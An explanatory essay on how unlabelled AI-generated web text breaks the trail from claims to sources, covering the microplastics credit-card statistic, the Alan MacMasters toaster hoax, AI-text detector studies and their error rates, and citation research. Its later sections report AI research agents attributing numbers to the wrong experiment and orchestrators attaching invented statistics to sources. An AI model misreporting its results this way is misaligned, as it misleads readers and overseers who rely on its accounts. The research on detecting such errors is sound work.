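# AI-generated text without attribution on the web, and the difficulty of tracing facts to their source

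## What does it take to trace a fact to its origin?

AI-generated text is text written by a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text that writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word or word piece. AI-assisted text is text that a person wrote with a model doing a substantial part of the drafting or rewriting. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, anyone with a browser has been able to produce such text in seconds. People and companies now post a great deal of it on websites and forums, often without mentioning the model, the prompt (the instructions they gave it) or the sources behind it. A reader who doubts a statement on such a page may find no source to trace it to.

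Tracing a fact means following it from the page where a reader found it back to whoever observed or measured it. This was already hard before LLMs existed.

### A credit card a week

*You're Breathing Microplastics* (2025), a blog post by the air purifier seller Jaspr, opens with the claim that people breathe in a credit card's worth of microplastics (plastic particles smaller than 5 millimetres) every week. By then the claim had spread worldwide, and the British fact-checking charity Full Fact had already traced it to its origin after finding it in a BBC Reel video and a BBC Future article.

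BBC Reel told Full Fact that its source was *How microplastics are transported and deposited in realistic upper airways?*, a paper by Islam, Rahman and colleagues published in the journal *Physics of Fluids* in June 2023. Islam and colleagues wrote in their introduction that people might inhale about 16.2 bits of plastic an hour, enough to make a credit card over a week. The journal's publisher put the comparison in the first line of its press release. Islam and colleagues had not measured this themselves. They cited a blog post by IQAir, an air purification company, and that post cited a scientific article from 2019.

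That article is where somebody finally measured something. Vianello, Jensen and colleagues (2019), in *Simulating human exposure to indoor airborne microplastics using a Breathing Thermal Manikin*, set up a dummy that simulates human breathing in three apartments and analysed the particles it took in. Every sample contained microplastics, at concentrations between 1.7 and 16.2 particles per cubic metre of air. Plastic made up 4% of the particles the team identified; 91% were protein, most of it probably shed skin. The article contains no estimate of the plastic's mass and no mention of credit cards. (Even Full Fact's careful account has a small slip here. It places the article in *Nature*, but the work appeared in *Scientific Reports*, a different journal from the same publisher.)

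Two errors were introduced between the apartment measurements and the blog posts. A concentration of 16.2 particles per cubic metre was reported as 16.2 particles per hour, although the dummy inhaled only about 11 an hour at that concentration. A mass that nobody had calculated was also added. When Full Fact asked Alvise Vianello, the lead author, he estimated from the team's data that the dummy would have inhaled about 33,094 nanograms a week in the worst of the three apartments. At that rate, inhaling five grams, the weight of a credit card, would take about 3,000 years.

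Full Fact guesses that the credit card in the claim about breathing came from a similar statistic about eating. De Wit and Bigaud (2019) wrote in *No Plastic in Nature*, a report for the conservation charity WWF, that an average person "could be ingesting" about 5 grams of plastic a week, the weight of a credit card. They were summarising a calculation by the University of Newcastle in Australia, based on 52 earlier studies. They set out its weak points, above all the lack of data on how much the particles weigh. They also described inhaled plastic as a negligible share of the total, so if Full Fact is right, the claim about breathing is at odds with the source of its comparison.

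After Full Fact got in touch, IQAir corrected its post, and several news outlets, including BBC Future, the *Independent* and LiveScience, corrected their articles. AIP Publishing, which publishes *Physics of Fluids*, amended its press release on 12 March 2024 with a note that the statistic was "an overestimate". The note understated the problem, because the study to which the statistic was traced did not estimate mass at all. Jaspr published its post fourteen months after the amendment.

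### Provenance, attribution and independence

Provenance is the record of where a text or claim came from and what happened to it on the way. The idea comes from archives and museums. *Where Provenance Ends, Knowledge Decays*, by the information architect Jessica Talisman, dates its formal use to 1841, when a French ministry ordered archives to group records by the body that created them rather than by subject. In a 1922 manual, the English archivist Hilary Jenkinson made an unbroken chain of custody the basis for trusting a record.

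Attribution is narrower than provenance. It means naming the source of a claim or the author of a text, whether a person or a model. The microplastics claim had attribution at nearly every step. BBC Reel could name a paper, which cited a blog, which cited an experiment. Its provenance was still broken, because the claim changed at one step while the citation stayed the same. Readers who didn't open the citation couldn't have known this.

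A primary source comes from whoever observed, measured or decided the matter in question, while a secondary source reports or interprets what others found. The same document can be both, depending on the claim. The paper by Islam and colleagues is a primary source for their own work on the airways, but a poor secondary source for how much plastic people inhale. The Newcastle study is a primary source for the five-gram calculation and a secondary source for the particle counts it used.

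People often check a claim by looking for a second source that agrees. The second source helps only if the two are independent, meaning that neither took the claim from the other and they don't both rely on a third. Suppose that sources of a certain kind get a fact wrong one time in ten. If two of them worked separately, both will be wrong about one time in a hundred, and they will make the same mistake less often than that. If one copied the other, both will be wrong one time in ten, the same as for a single source.

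The claim that people eat 5 grams of plastic a week is a good test because so many sources repeat it. In June 2019, Jacobo (2019) wrote for ABC News, in *Humans consume the equivalent of a credit card worth of plastic*, that people "are consuming" that amount, dropping the "could" in the WWF report. The World Economic Forum (2019) ran an article on the same Newcastle study, and scientific papers followed. Pletz (2022), in *Ingested microplastics*, reviewed the calculation and noted that two later estimates, fifty plastic bags a year and a credit card a week, both rest on the Newcastle analysis. That analysis, published in 2021, gave a range of 0.1 to 5 grams, so the widely repeated figure is the top of the range. Mohamed Nor and colleagues separately calculated a median of 4.1 *micrograms* a week for adults, less than a millionth of 5 grams.

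At least five publications support the larger figure and one supports the smaller, but each figure has only one origin. Deciding between them means comparing the methods that produced them rather than counting publications.

### Citogenesis and the man who invented the toaster

A claim can also seem confirmed by later sources that copied it from the first one. This circular sourcing is an old problem in journalism and intelligence work. Its best-known name, "citogenesis", is a pun on cytogenesis, the formation of cells. The name comes from *Citogenesis*, a strip of 16 November 2011 in Randall Munroe's web comic xkcd. In the strip, a man types into Wikipedia that Steven Chu, the US energy secretary, designed the "scroll lock" key in a college project. A rushed writer copies this into an article. Surprised readers flag the Wikipedia sentence for review, and a passing editor cites the article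 as its source. Other writers now have a real source, and they repeat the claim.

Less than three months later, some British students did nearly this. Marco Silva reconstructed what happened for the BBC's *Alan MacMasters*, published in November 2022. On 6 February 2012, a university lecturer warned a class against using Wikipedia as a source and mentioned a friend who had put their own name on the site as the inventor of the toaster. One of the students, whom Silva calls Alex, opened the page and replaced the name with that of the friend in the next seat, Alan MacMasters, so the article credited him with inventing the toaster in Edinburgh in 1893. None of them knew who really invented it. The *Daily Mirror* soon listed MacMasters's toaster among great British inventions.

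In February 2013 Alex gave MacMasters his own Wikipedia article, using a photograph of himself, edited to look Victorian, as the portrait. Over the following years he added ever sillier details, including work on the lighting of the London Underground. Newspapers and websites repeated the details, and Alex cited their articles in Wikipedia. "I would cite them, and they would become fact," he told Silva. More than a dozen books named MacMasters as the toaster's inventor. The Scottish government's Brand Scotland website claimed the toaster as a Scottish invention, and a primary school held a day of activities in his memory. In 2018 the Bank of England included him in a list of 989 candidates for the new £50 note, then removed him after extra checks.

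The hoax was exposed in July 2022, after Adam, a 15-year-old in Kent, heard about MacMasters from a teacher and thought that somebody had edited the portrait. He posted his suspicion on Reddit. Members of Wikipediocracy, a forum of Wikipedia critics, took it up, and in less than a day Wikipedia's editors had nominated the article for deletion. Within a week the article had a "hoax" label. The curators and collectors Silva consulted credit Frank Shailor with the first patent for a commercially successful toaster, which he filed for General Electric in 1909.

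For ten years, following the usual advice to check a Wikipedia article's references would have made a reader more confident in the MacMasters story, because the references were real and they agreed. Adam caught the one thing in the article that Alex had not been able to get a newspaper to repeat. Checking dates would also have worked, because an inventor active in 1893 should appear in some source from before February 2012, and MacMasters could not.

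### How a language model comes by what it writes

Wikipedia's edit history at least preserves each change, with its date and the account that made it, so the hoax's first appearance could be found. A claim that passes through an LLM usually loses that record.

Developers train a language model on an enormous collection of text, which they break into tokens (words or pieces of words). The model predicts each token from the ones before it. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions, to make the correct token more likely next time. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and answer questions. The final weights don't store the documents as separate files or contain entries that link facts to their sources.

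The model computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If somebody had trained a model on web pages and books in 2021 and asked it who invented the electric toaster, "Alan MacMasters" might well have been the most likely continuation, because the name so often followed such words. A dozen books that had copied Wikipedia would have raised the probability much as a dozen independent books would.

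When a model answers from training, even a correct answer comes without a record of the documents that made it likely. Talisman calls the weights "a provenance-free zone". Talisman's essay, a polemic by a practitioner, also claims that a model has no internal state that distinguishes recalling a fact from inventing one, but the argument about provenance does not depend on that stronger claim. If a user asks for a source, the model writes one the same way it wrote the answer, and sometimes the work it names does not exist.

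With retrieval, the software around the model searches the web or a collection of documents, fetches some pages and gives their text to the model together with the question. The model still writes token by token, but the fetched text strongly affects which tokens are likely. The software can also show links to the pages, which give a reader somewhere to start. But a sentence in the answer may not come from those pages, because the model's training still shapes its wording and can fill gaps in the pages. The pages themselves can also be wrong. If a retrieval system had fetched Jaspr's post, it could have repeated the false claim that people inhale a credit card's worth of plastic every week and correctly cited the post as its source.

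### Who wrote it, what it rests on, whether anyone checked

A page can leave out any of these while supplying the others, and people who argue about AI text often run them together.

A clinic's web page on a medicine may list the trials behind it and name the pharmacist who checked the text against them, without indicating whether a nurse, an advertising agency or an LLM wrote it. Attribution can be wrong without affecting the substance. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (El Louadi, 2025) retells the case of Jaroslav Hlava, who published an article on dysentery in Czech in 1887. A German journal printed an abstract that omitted Hlava's name and put the Czech title, *O Uplavici* ("About Dysentery"), in its place. For fifty years, medical writers credited Hlava's research to a nonexistent Dr O. Uplavici, until Clifford Dobell corrected the error in 1938.

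Even a page that looks respectable may not give the source of a fact. A newspaper column may be written by a doctor and reviewed by an editor with medical training, yet cite no source for a striking percentage. Readers can decide whether to trust the doctor and the editor, but they cannot check the evidence they used.

De Wit and Bigaud signed the WWF report, named the Newcastle study and described its method and limits. They also wrote that specialists thought the numbers realistic. But readers in June 2019 had no recalculation by an outsider. Pletz published one only in 2022, long after the credit card comparison had become common knowledge.

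It also matters which claims someone checked. Peer reviewers for *Physics of Fluids* read the paper by Islam and colleagues before it appeared, but they let the sentence about the credit card through, as reviewers tend to do with sentences in introductions.

Knowing that an LLM wrote a page does not tell readers whether the page gives its sources or whether anyone checked it against them. If a company states that a model drafted the summary of its annual accounts, links to the accounts and has an accountant compare the figures line by line, its readers are better off than readers of the MacMasters article were, even though a human wrote that article and gave references.

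## How much of the web is written by AI, and how reliable are the detectors behind the figures?

Few web pages are labeled as AI-written. To find out how much of the web comes from LLMs, researchers run a sample of pages through a detector, software that estimates from wording alone whether an AI wrote a text. The results depend on which pages they sample, how much AI involvement a page needs to be counted, and how often the detector is wrong. Estimates for 2025 and 2026 range from a tenth of all pages to half of all new articles.

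### Three measurements

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) measured AI text on the web. They drew 10,000 random English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots of the publicly accessible web, saved by the non-profit archive Common Crawl between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page from 0 (fully human-written) to 1 (fully AI-generated) using Open Pangram, a model that the detection company Pangram released for researchers, and counted pages that scored 0.2 or more. In the July 2026 sample, 10% of pages reached that threshold (9.6% before rounding, according to the newspaper The National). Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the share was 35%.

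Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, measured only new websites. By mid-2025, version 3 of Pangram's commercial detector marked about 35% of them as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from practically none before ChatGPT. The team drew 33 monthly samples, covering August 2022 to May 2025, from the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. They aimed for 10,000 addresses a month, at most one per website, and retrieved the earliest copy of each. They tested the longest paragraph of each English page and excluded pages where it had fewer than 100 words. Pangram supported the work with a research grant, which the team applied for after comparing four detectors and choosing Pangram's.

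The highest figure comes from *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) by Graphite, a marketing agency that helps companies attract search traffic. Graphite ran 55,400 English articles and "listicles" (articles written as lists) from Common Crawl through three commercial detectors, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero, and averaged the results. The articles were at least 100 words long and dated between January 2020 and March 2026. The share that was mainly AI-generated reached 35.9% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 49.6% in the first quarter of 2025. It has stayed close to half since then, and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026. An earlier edition gave figures about three points higher. It relied on one detector, Surfer, which wrongly marked 4.2% of human-written articles as AI, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

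### Why the figures differ

A recipe posted in 2011 can still appear in a snapshot from July 2026 and count towards Pew's total, although no chatbot could have written it. Suppose that a quarter of the pages in a snapshot were newer than ChatGPT, and that the detector flagged 35% of those and 1% of the older ones. It would flag 9.5% of all pages, almost exactly what Pew found. But the proportion of newer pages can't be confirmed from the data, because most pages don't record when they were written.

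According to Pew Research Center's methodology, 10% to 15% of pages have a publication date in their code. The 35% figure therefore describes at most 1,500 of the 10,000 pages in the July sample, and fewer once the older dated pages are excluded. The dated pages also probably lean towards articles, because publishing software for blogs and news sites usually adds a date automatically, while a roofer's price list or a hotel's home page tends to have none.

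Bestvater and colleagues note that their 35% is in line with the 35% found by Dolezal and colleagues, but the match is weaker support than it appears to be, partly because the two figures measure different things. The Bestvater figure covers dated pages published over more than three years, as they stood in July 2026. The Dolezal figure covers sites that the Internet Archive first saved in a single month of 2025, some of which may have existed for years before then. Both teams also used detectors from the same company, Pangram, so a blind spot in its method could affect both figures in the same way. Under the standard of independence in the previous section, the two studies therefore count as somewhat less than two sources.

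Graphite sampled only articles, leaving out pages such as shop pages, forum threads and company home pages. Companies publish articles in bulk to attract visitors from search engines, and an LLM writes them for a small fraction of the hundreds of dollars that a human writer may charge. A sample of recent articles should therefore contain more AI text than a sample of the whole web.

The cut-offs also differ, though they explain less of the gap between the figures. Pew's cut-off of 0.2 is near the human end of Open Pangram's scale. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) divides the same model's scores into human-written text below 0.16, AI-edited text up to 0.63, and AI-generated text above that. Pew's 10% can therefore include pages that a person wrote and an LLM revised. Graphite counted an article only if Pangram or Copyleaks attributed more of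 it to AI than to a human, or if GPTZero labelled it "AI" or "mixed". Graphite's rule is stricter and should produce a lower number, but its figure is the highest of the three, so the choice of pages must matter more.

### Commercial, government and university sites

Bestvater and colleagues also split their pages by the ending of the web address. The table gives their half-yearly averages.

| Ending | Flagged, first half of 2021 | Flagged, from January 2026 | Pages in the 2026 samples |
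|---|---|---|---|
| .com | 1.09% | 9.35% | 41,116 |
| .org | 0.83% | 4.59% | 6,363 |
| .edu | 0.57% | 1.03% | 1,571 |
| .gov | 0.41% | 0.76% | 669 |

The rise on .com and .org addresses is clear. The .gov figure for 2026 amounts to about five pages out of 669, and it was higher, at 1.72%, in the second half of 2024. A handful of pages can noticeably change figures this small. They also lie within the range that the detector produced in 2021 and 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text. The table therefore supports the conclusion that AI text was much rarer on American university and government sites than on commercial ones, but it can't show whether it increased there.

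### How a detector works

Some detectors use an LLM to measure how predictable a text is. The software runs the model through an existing text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. From these it calculates the text's perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens) )

Here N is the number of tokens. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. More predictable text has lower perplexity, and text from an LLM tends to score low because the LLM that wrote it kept choosing likely tokens.

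The weakness of this method is that people also write predictable text. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) gives the Declaration of Independence as an example. It appears so often in LLMs' training data that they can predict it nearly word for word, so a perplexity detector tends to mistake it for machine writing. Writers with a small English vocabulary run the same risk. Pangram tested two such detectors on 91 human texts (apparently the essays by learners of English that Emi and Spero also used). Binoculars wrongly flagged 56% of them as AI-written, and Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged 67%.

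Pangram's own detector is a neural network trained on examples of human and AI writing. Emi and Spero, who work at the company, started with about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, before AI text was common. For some of these, they had LLMs write a "mirror", a text that closely matches the original in content. One way to do this is to ask an LLM to invent a title for a human essay and then write an essay with that title. Because the two texts have similar content, the network has to learn from how they are written rather than from their topic.

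Adding more pairs soon stopped helping because most were too easy to tell apart. So after the first round of training, Emi and Spero ran the classifier over the large pool of human documents and collected those it wrongly marked as AI. They added these to the training set with new mirrors and trained again. Each round concentrates on the human writing that looks most like AI writing, which is how the company lowered the false positive rate, the share of human-written texts wrongly marked as AI.

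Newer versions also estimate how much an AI contributed. The company trained Open Pangram on 60,000 texts, including human-written ones edited by GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. Pangram reports that texts edited with the "Fix any mistakes" command in the writing assistant Grammarly score close to human, and that "Make it more detailed" raises the score.

A classifier of this kind measures how closely a text resembles the examples it learned from, and its errors come from relying on that resemblance. It has no access to chat logs and doesn't look for a matching copy of the text.

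### Error rates on test sets and on the open web

Pangram's commercial detector now rarely mistakes human writing for AI writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, tested version 4.1 on 9,687 English texts written by people, and it flagged none. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but outsiders report similar results. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested version 3.3.2 on 5,000 abstracts published in a scientific journal between 2009 and 2018, and it flagged one. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) quotes a University of Chicago study that found "essentially zero" errors of either kind on medium-length and long passages.

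These rates apply when only an "AI" verdict counts as AI use. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that both Pangram and GPTZero produce many more false positives when a "mixed" verdict also counts.

The open model that Pew used is less accurate than Pangram's commercial detector. It flagged about 1% of pages as AI-written in the snapshots from 2021 and most of 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Earlier LLMs were available then, but few people published text with them, and Pangram's commercial version 3.3 gave very low figures for the same period when the team ran a subset of pages through it. The 1% is therefore mostly human writing that the open model mislabeled. The two models agreed on 96% of 62,370 pages from seven snapshots, but they would agree on roughly 90% by chance because both label most pages human. Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement,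 was 0.61, where 1 is perfect agreement.

A larger test gave a similar result. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, 30 of them from before 2022. They set Open Pangram's cut-off so that it flagged 1% of human texts in a standard test collection. It flagged 4.5% of real English pages from before 2022, and 28.5% of pages from that period that mix English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular websites, which suggests that something in a site's template triggered them. The team also ran Pangram's commercial version 4 on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

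Missed AI text is the bigger problem, and test collections can understate it. Graphite had three current LLMs write 2,000 articles each, and its three detectors missed between 0.07% and 1.97% of them on average, but no human had edited the articles.

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 freshly generated ones, and both detectors classified all of them correctly. The researchers then collected 105 recent articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishers of AI-generated material. Pangram labelled 30 of these articles human and 17 mixed. After the researchers reclassified the mixed articles as either human or AI, Pangram had missed 31.4% of the 105 and GPTZero about 30%. These rates assume that AI wrote all 105, which the researchers considered reasonable but couldn't verify. If some of the sites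 also publish articles by people, or copy them from elsewhere, the true miss rates are lower. The two detectors gave different results for 19 of the 105 articles, so at least one detector was wrong about each of those.

Outside the laboratory, new models keep arriving, and people use them to rework existing text. Nakajima and Mizuno tested how well the detector Pangram handles both at once. They had 23 versions of LLMs from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba condense human-written abstracts into key points and expand these into new abstracts, then ran 400 from each version through Pangram. They counted a miss only when Pangram classified an abstract as fully human-written. Pangram missed 6.5% of the abstracts by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta.

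Detectors that the two researchers trained themselves also failed suddenly. One trained only on Meta's earlier models caught 3.8% of Muse-Glimmer's abstracts, although detectors trained in the same way had caught over 99% just before that release. The failures came where a new model's vocabulary differed most from its predecessors'. Running 23 specialised detectors side by side caught nearly all the AI-written abstracts, but wrongly flagged 11.9% of the human ones. On 30 September 2026, Pangram retired the version they tested. Its successors may do better on Muse-Glimmer, but a later model could cause the same problem.

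It isn't always clear what counts as an error on edited text. In one of the collections that Desai and colleagues used, the lightest AI edits change a median of 2% of the words, but the collection still labels the result as AI prose. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold, so the team left Pangram's results on such texts out of its score. The team also found that general chatbots have become good detectors. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts, the same as Pangram, and flagged one of the 9,687 human texts. But when a person supplied the ideas and an AI wrote the prose, even the most accurate chatbot recognised it as AI only 81% of the time.

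### Correcting the count

Anyone who knows a detector's error rates can correct a raw count. Let *p* be the true share of AI pages, *s* the share of AI pages that the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The detector then flags

flagged share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

and it follows that

*p* = (flagged share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate form of this correction, in which the error rates vary with the language, length and type of site. They estimate that 24% of all pages with a reasonable amount of text contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The estimate is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. By domain, it is 29.5% for .com, 14.6% for .org, 6.1% for .edu and 5.8% for .gov. The order is the same as in Pew's table, but the .com figure is five times the .gov figure instead of twelve times,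 and the .gov and .edu figures are clearly above zero in these estimates.

The English estimate of 32.8% is more than three times Pew's 9.6%, though it comes from the same archive a month later and largely uses the same detector. Visokay and colleagues criticise Pew for reporting uncorrected detector flags, but missed AI pages alone can't explain the gap. They measured a 72.5% detection rate for fully AI-generated English text. If Pew's model caught AI pages at that rate and had a false positive rate of 1%, the formula would raise Pew's estimate only to 12%. Pew's procedure would have had to miss nearly three-quarters of all AI pages to reduce 32.8% to 9.6%.

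The estimates may differ partly because the teams gave the model different text. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other boilerplate, then dropped pages with fewer than 500 characters left. Pew used Common Crawl's ready-made plain text, which usually keeps the menus, and a few AI-written paragraphs among them may not raise a page's score to 0.2. The cut-offs probably differed too, since the model flagged 4.5% of old English pages in one study and about 1% in the other. Until somebody runs both procedures on the same pages, the two studies together support only a range, from about a tenth to about a third of English pages in the summer of 2026.

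They agree that the share is growing. Visokay and colleagues put the growth at 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and at 8.1 points a year since. This growth and Graphite's finding of no growth among new articles over the second period can both be true, because if LLMs write half of all new articles every year, their share of the whole web still rises as those articles accumulate. The faster rise needs another explanation, such as AI text spreading to other kinds of page. Visokay and colleagues trace almost four-fifths of the increase to the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them. These are mostly the sites of small businesses, local organisations and individuals, and their pages are often not articles.

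### What a flag means for a single page

Researchers can correct for a detector's errors across thousands of pages, but a reader checking a single page cannot. How far to trust a flag depends on the detector and on the base rate, which is the share of AI text among pages of that kind.

The reliability of a detector's flags depends on how common AI text is in the pages it checks. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 1% of human text. If 1,000 of 10,000 pages are AI-written, it flags 900 of them and 90 of the 9,000 human pages, so about 91% of its flags are correct. If 100 of the 10,000 pages are AI-written, it flags 90 of them and 99 of the 9,900 human pages, so only about 48% of its flags are correct.

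Better detectors reduce this effect. With the one false flag in 5,000 that Nakajima and Mizuno measured, about 98% of flags would be right even in the second case. With the error rates that Visokay and colleagues found for Open Pangram on English pages, only about 64% would be right in the first case and 14% in the second. So a reader who is told that a page was flagged needs to know the detector, its version and the cut-off used. Pangram warns against using its open models to enforce rules on AI use at school or work.

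Articles that a detector doesn't flag may also be AI-written. If half of new articles are AI-written, as Graphite estimates, and a detector misses 30% of them, as in the test by Allaham and Diakopoulos, nearly one in four unflagged articles is AI-written.

Checking more pages from the same site, or running a second detector, helps only to the extent that the errors are independent. If twenty flagged pages share a template, one quirk in the template may have caused all twenty flags. Detectors from the same company also tend to fail on the same texts. In one test collection, Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's version 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the open model had missed, but only 4% of those the open model had caught.

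Some texts are too short for detectors to judge reliably. When Dolezal and colleagues tested the detector Binoculars on texts of ten words or fewer, it correctly identified 61.6% of the AI-written ones but also flagged 35% of the human-written ones as AI. Three of the four detectors they tested did very well on texts above 50 words, but many product descriptions and comments are shorter than that.

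Detectors can also misjudge long documents with several authors. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) describes a test of Pangram 4.1 on a 2024 article that openly includes passages by ChatGPT. The detector rated the whole document 93% human and placed some of the ChatGPT passages in segments that it marked as human with high confidence. In another trial, sentences changed category when only the surrounding text had changed.

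An unconfirmed detector flag can have severe consequences for a writer. Visokay and colleagues recount that in October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing placed its winning story under review, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The writer denies using AI, and the organisers had not reached a conclusion when the researchers wrote.

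## How does unlabelled AI text break the trail from a claim to its source?

Even a detector that correctly classifies a page doesn't help a reader find the sources of its claims. A claim can lose its source when a model first writes it, when someone copies it out of the chat, or when another person or model rewrites the copy.

### Answers from training

For Plagiarism Today's *Why You Can't Fact-Check AI*, a blogger asked six chatbots how the Enlightenment changed the way people view authorship and creativity. Only Copilot and Perplexity gave any sources. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek cited nothing, though ChatGPT's answer made dozens of claims in about 500 words. The blogger had got many citations when asking for news stories, probably because chatbots search the web for such questions and answer general ones from training. Gemini's "Double Check" tool uses Google to find pages that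 agree or disagree with its answer. Those pages can help a reader judge the answer, but the model didn't use them to write it.

A reader could also ask the model where its answer came from. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models and showed that models can sometimes tell whether they used a document in the conversation or their training. In one set-up, a model is told to rely on a document that states the capital of France is Tokyo, and it answers "Tokyo". The team then deleted the document from the cache, which stores intermediate results for each token of a conversation, and asked for the source. The models still named the document as the source. When the team replaced the cached results for the question and answer with those from a run that had used a different source, every model's report changed to match that run.

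So when the model answers, it leaves a trace of the kind of source it used, and it draws on that trace later. The trace distinguishes only "the document" from "training", without identifying any training document, and it lasts only as long as the software keeps the cache. The team kept only runs in which the model's first report was right, so the experiment doesn't show how often such reports are right in general.

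Language models lack a record of their sources because of how developers train them, and researchers have tried training them differently. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, attached a code to each of 100,000 short documents about fictional people, trained models on them, and then taught the models to give the code along with an answer. They report reasonable success on documents left out of the citation training. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, used Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and web pages, with the title as the code. When the title was added to the end of each document, the models learned to cite passages they had memorised word for word, but could rarely cite the source of a fact expressed in other words. Training them on generated questions and answers that link each fact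 to its document's title raised citation precision by up to 30.2 percentage points.

These were small models, and the software limited them to a list of known titles. Each fact in Khalifa's collection also came from a single document, whereas a fact on the web may appear on thousands of pages. Naming one page that contains the fact doesn't show that the model learned it there. *NanoKnow* (2026) describes finding where in its training data an ordinary model learned something as an open research question.

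### Answers with links

Retrieval gives a model pages to cite, but the links in its answer may still be wrong. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the web addresses cited by ten models and research agents. Depending on the system, between 5% and 18% didn't open. Between 3% and 13% also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, so they probably never existed, although the archive is incomplete. The share of dead links fell below 1% when three newer models used a tool to check links as they wrote.

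It is harder to establish that a model used the page it cites than that the page supports the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) found that up to 57% of citations were to pages the model hadn't relied on. In such cases, the model may already have had the answer from training and added a page that agreed with it. The page still supports the claim, which may be enough for a reader checking whether it is true, but a reader trying to trace the claim ends up at a document it didn't come from.

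Agents that write long research reports can lose a source at several steps. Typically, one model searches and extracts passages, another turns them into notes with citations, and a third writes the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a game of telephone and traces faulty sentences in reports by three open-source systems back through the notes. In the best system, Nvidia's AI-Q, the cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims that needed a citation, compared with 28.5% and 7.1% in the other two.

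Hirsch and colleagues distinguish four errors. A model can write something that its input doesn't support, use a note that had no citation, drop a note's citation, or keep only some of the citations it needs. In AI-Q, 3.8% of passages extracted word for word from a single page had errors, compared with 70.8% of sentences in notes that combined several pages. In the weakest system, the orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it. The percentages are approximate, because an LLM did the grading and its labels matched human graders' labels on only 76% of 50 test sentences.

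An agent can also put a real number in the wrong place. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers by nine AI research agents that had run their own experiments and written up the results. The benchmark's organisers had published the agents' working files, so the team could trace each number. They labelled 256 numbers, including 211 reported results. The files supported 158 of the results. Another 47 appeared in the files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run, and the remaining six had no source the team could find. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers had been taken from the wrong place in the files.

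In one paper, an agent reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the files show that the score came from the older method used for comparison. In another, an agent reported that a technique multiplied the number of certain quantum operations by 1.57, but the matching 1.57 in the files was the running time, in seconds, of one step of the program.

The team concludes that agents misattribute real numbers more often than they invent them. The 81% is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. When the researchers changed the last digits of reported numbers to make them wrong, 88% of the altered values still matched an entry. If an agent had made up the 1.57, it would probably have been put in the same category. Their warning about checking applies whether the numbers were misattributed or invented, because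 searching the files for each number would have approved 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones.

The team's own checking program also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. Of the 85 numbers the program approved, 78 were correctly sourced, but it approved only about a third of all correctly sourced numbers. Failing to trace a number is therefore poor evidence that the number is wrong.

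### Copying and rewriting

Alfaqeeh and colleagues could do this work because they had the files. While a chat is open, its user can at least see the model's name, the prompt, the date and any links. Someone who pastes the answer into a web page usually omits all of these details.

A claim in AI-generated text may have come from the prompt. If a shop owner asks for an article on why people inhale a credit card's worth of plastic every week, the model may simply expand on the claim. The article looks researched, though its only source is what the owner already believed.

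Losing a source's date can make old information look new. AIP Publishing amended its press release about the credit card in March 2024. A model whose training data ends before then may repeat the original figure, and if someone publishes its answer in 2026, the page will be dated 2026. A reader who trusts the more recent source would pick the wrong figure.

Links often disappear when someone pastes an answer as plain text, leaving only numbers in brackets. Hirsch and colleagues found that one system sometimes cited the ID numbers of its own internal notes, which mean nothing to anyone outside the system even before the text is copied. *Preserving Attribution and Accountability in AI-Scale Systems* argues that copying and recombining text weakens the connection between a claim, its author and when it was made, but gives no data on how often this happens.

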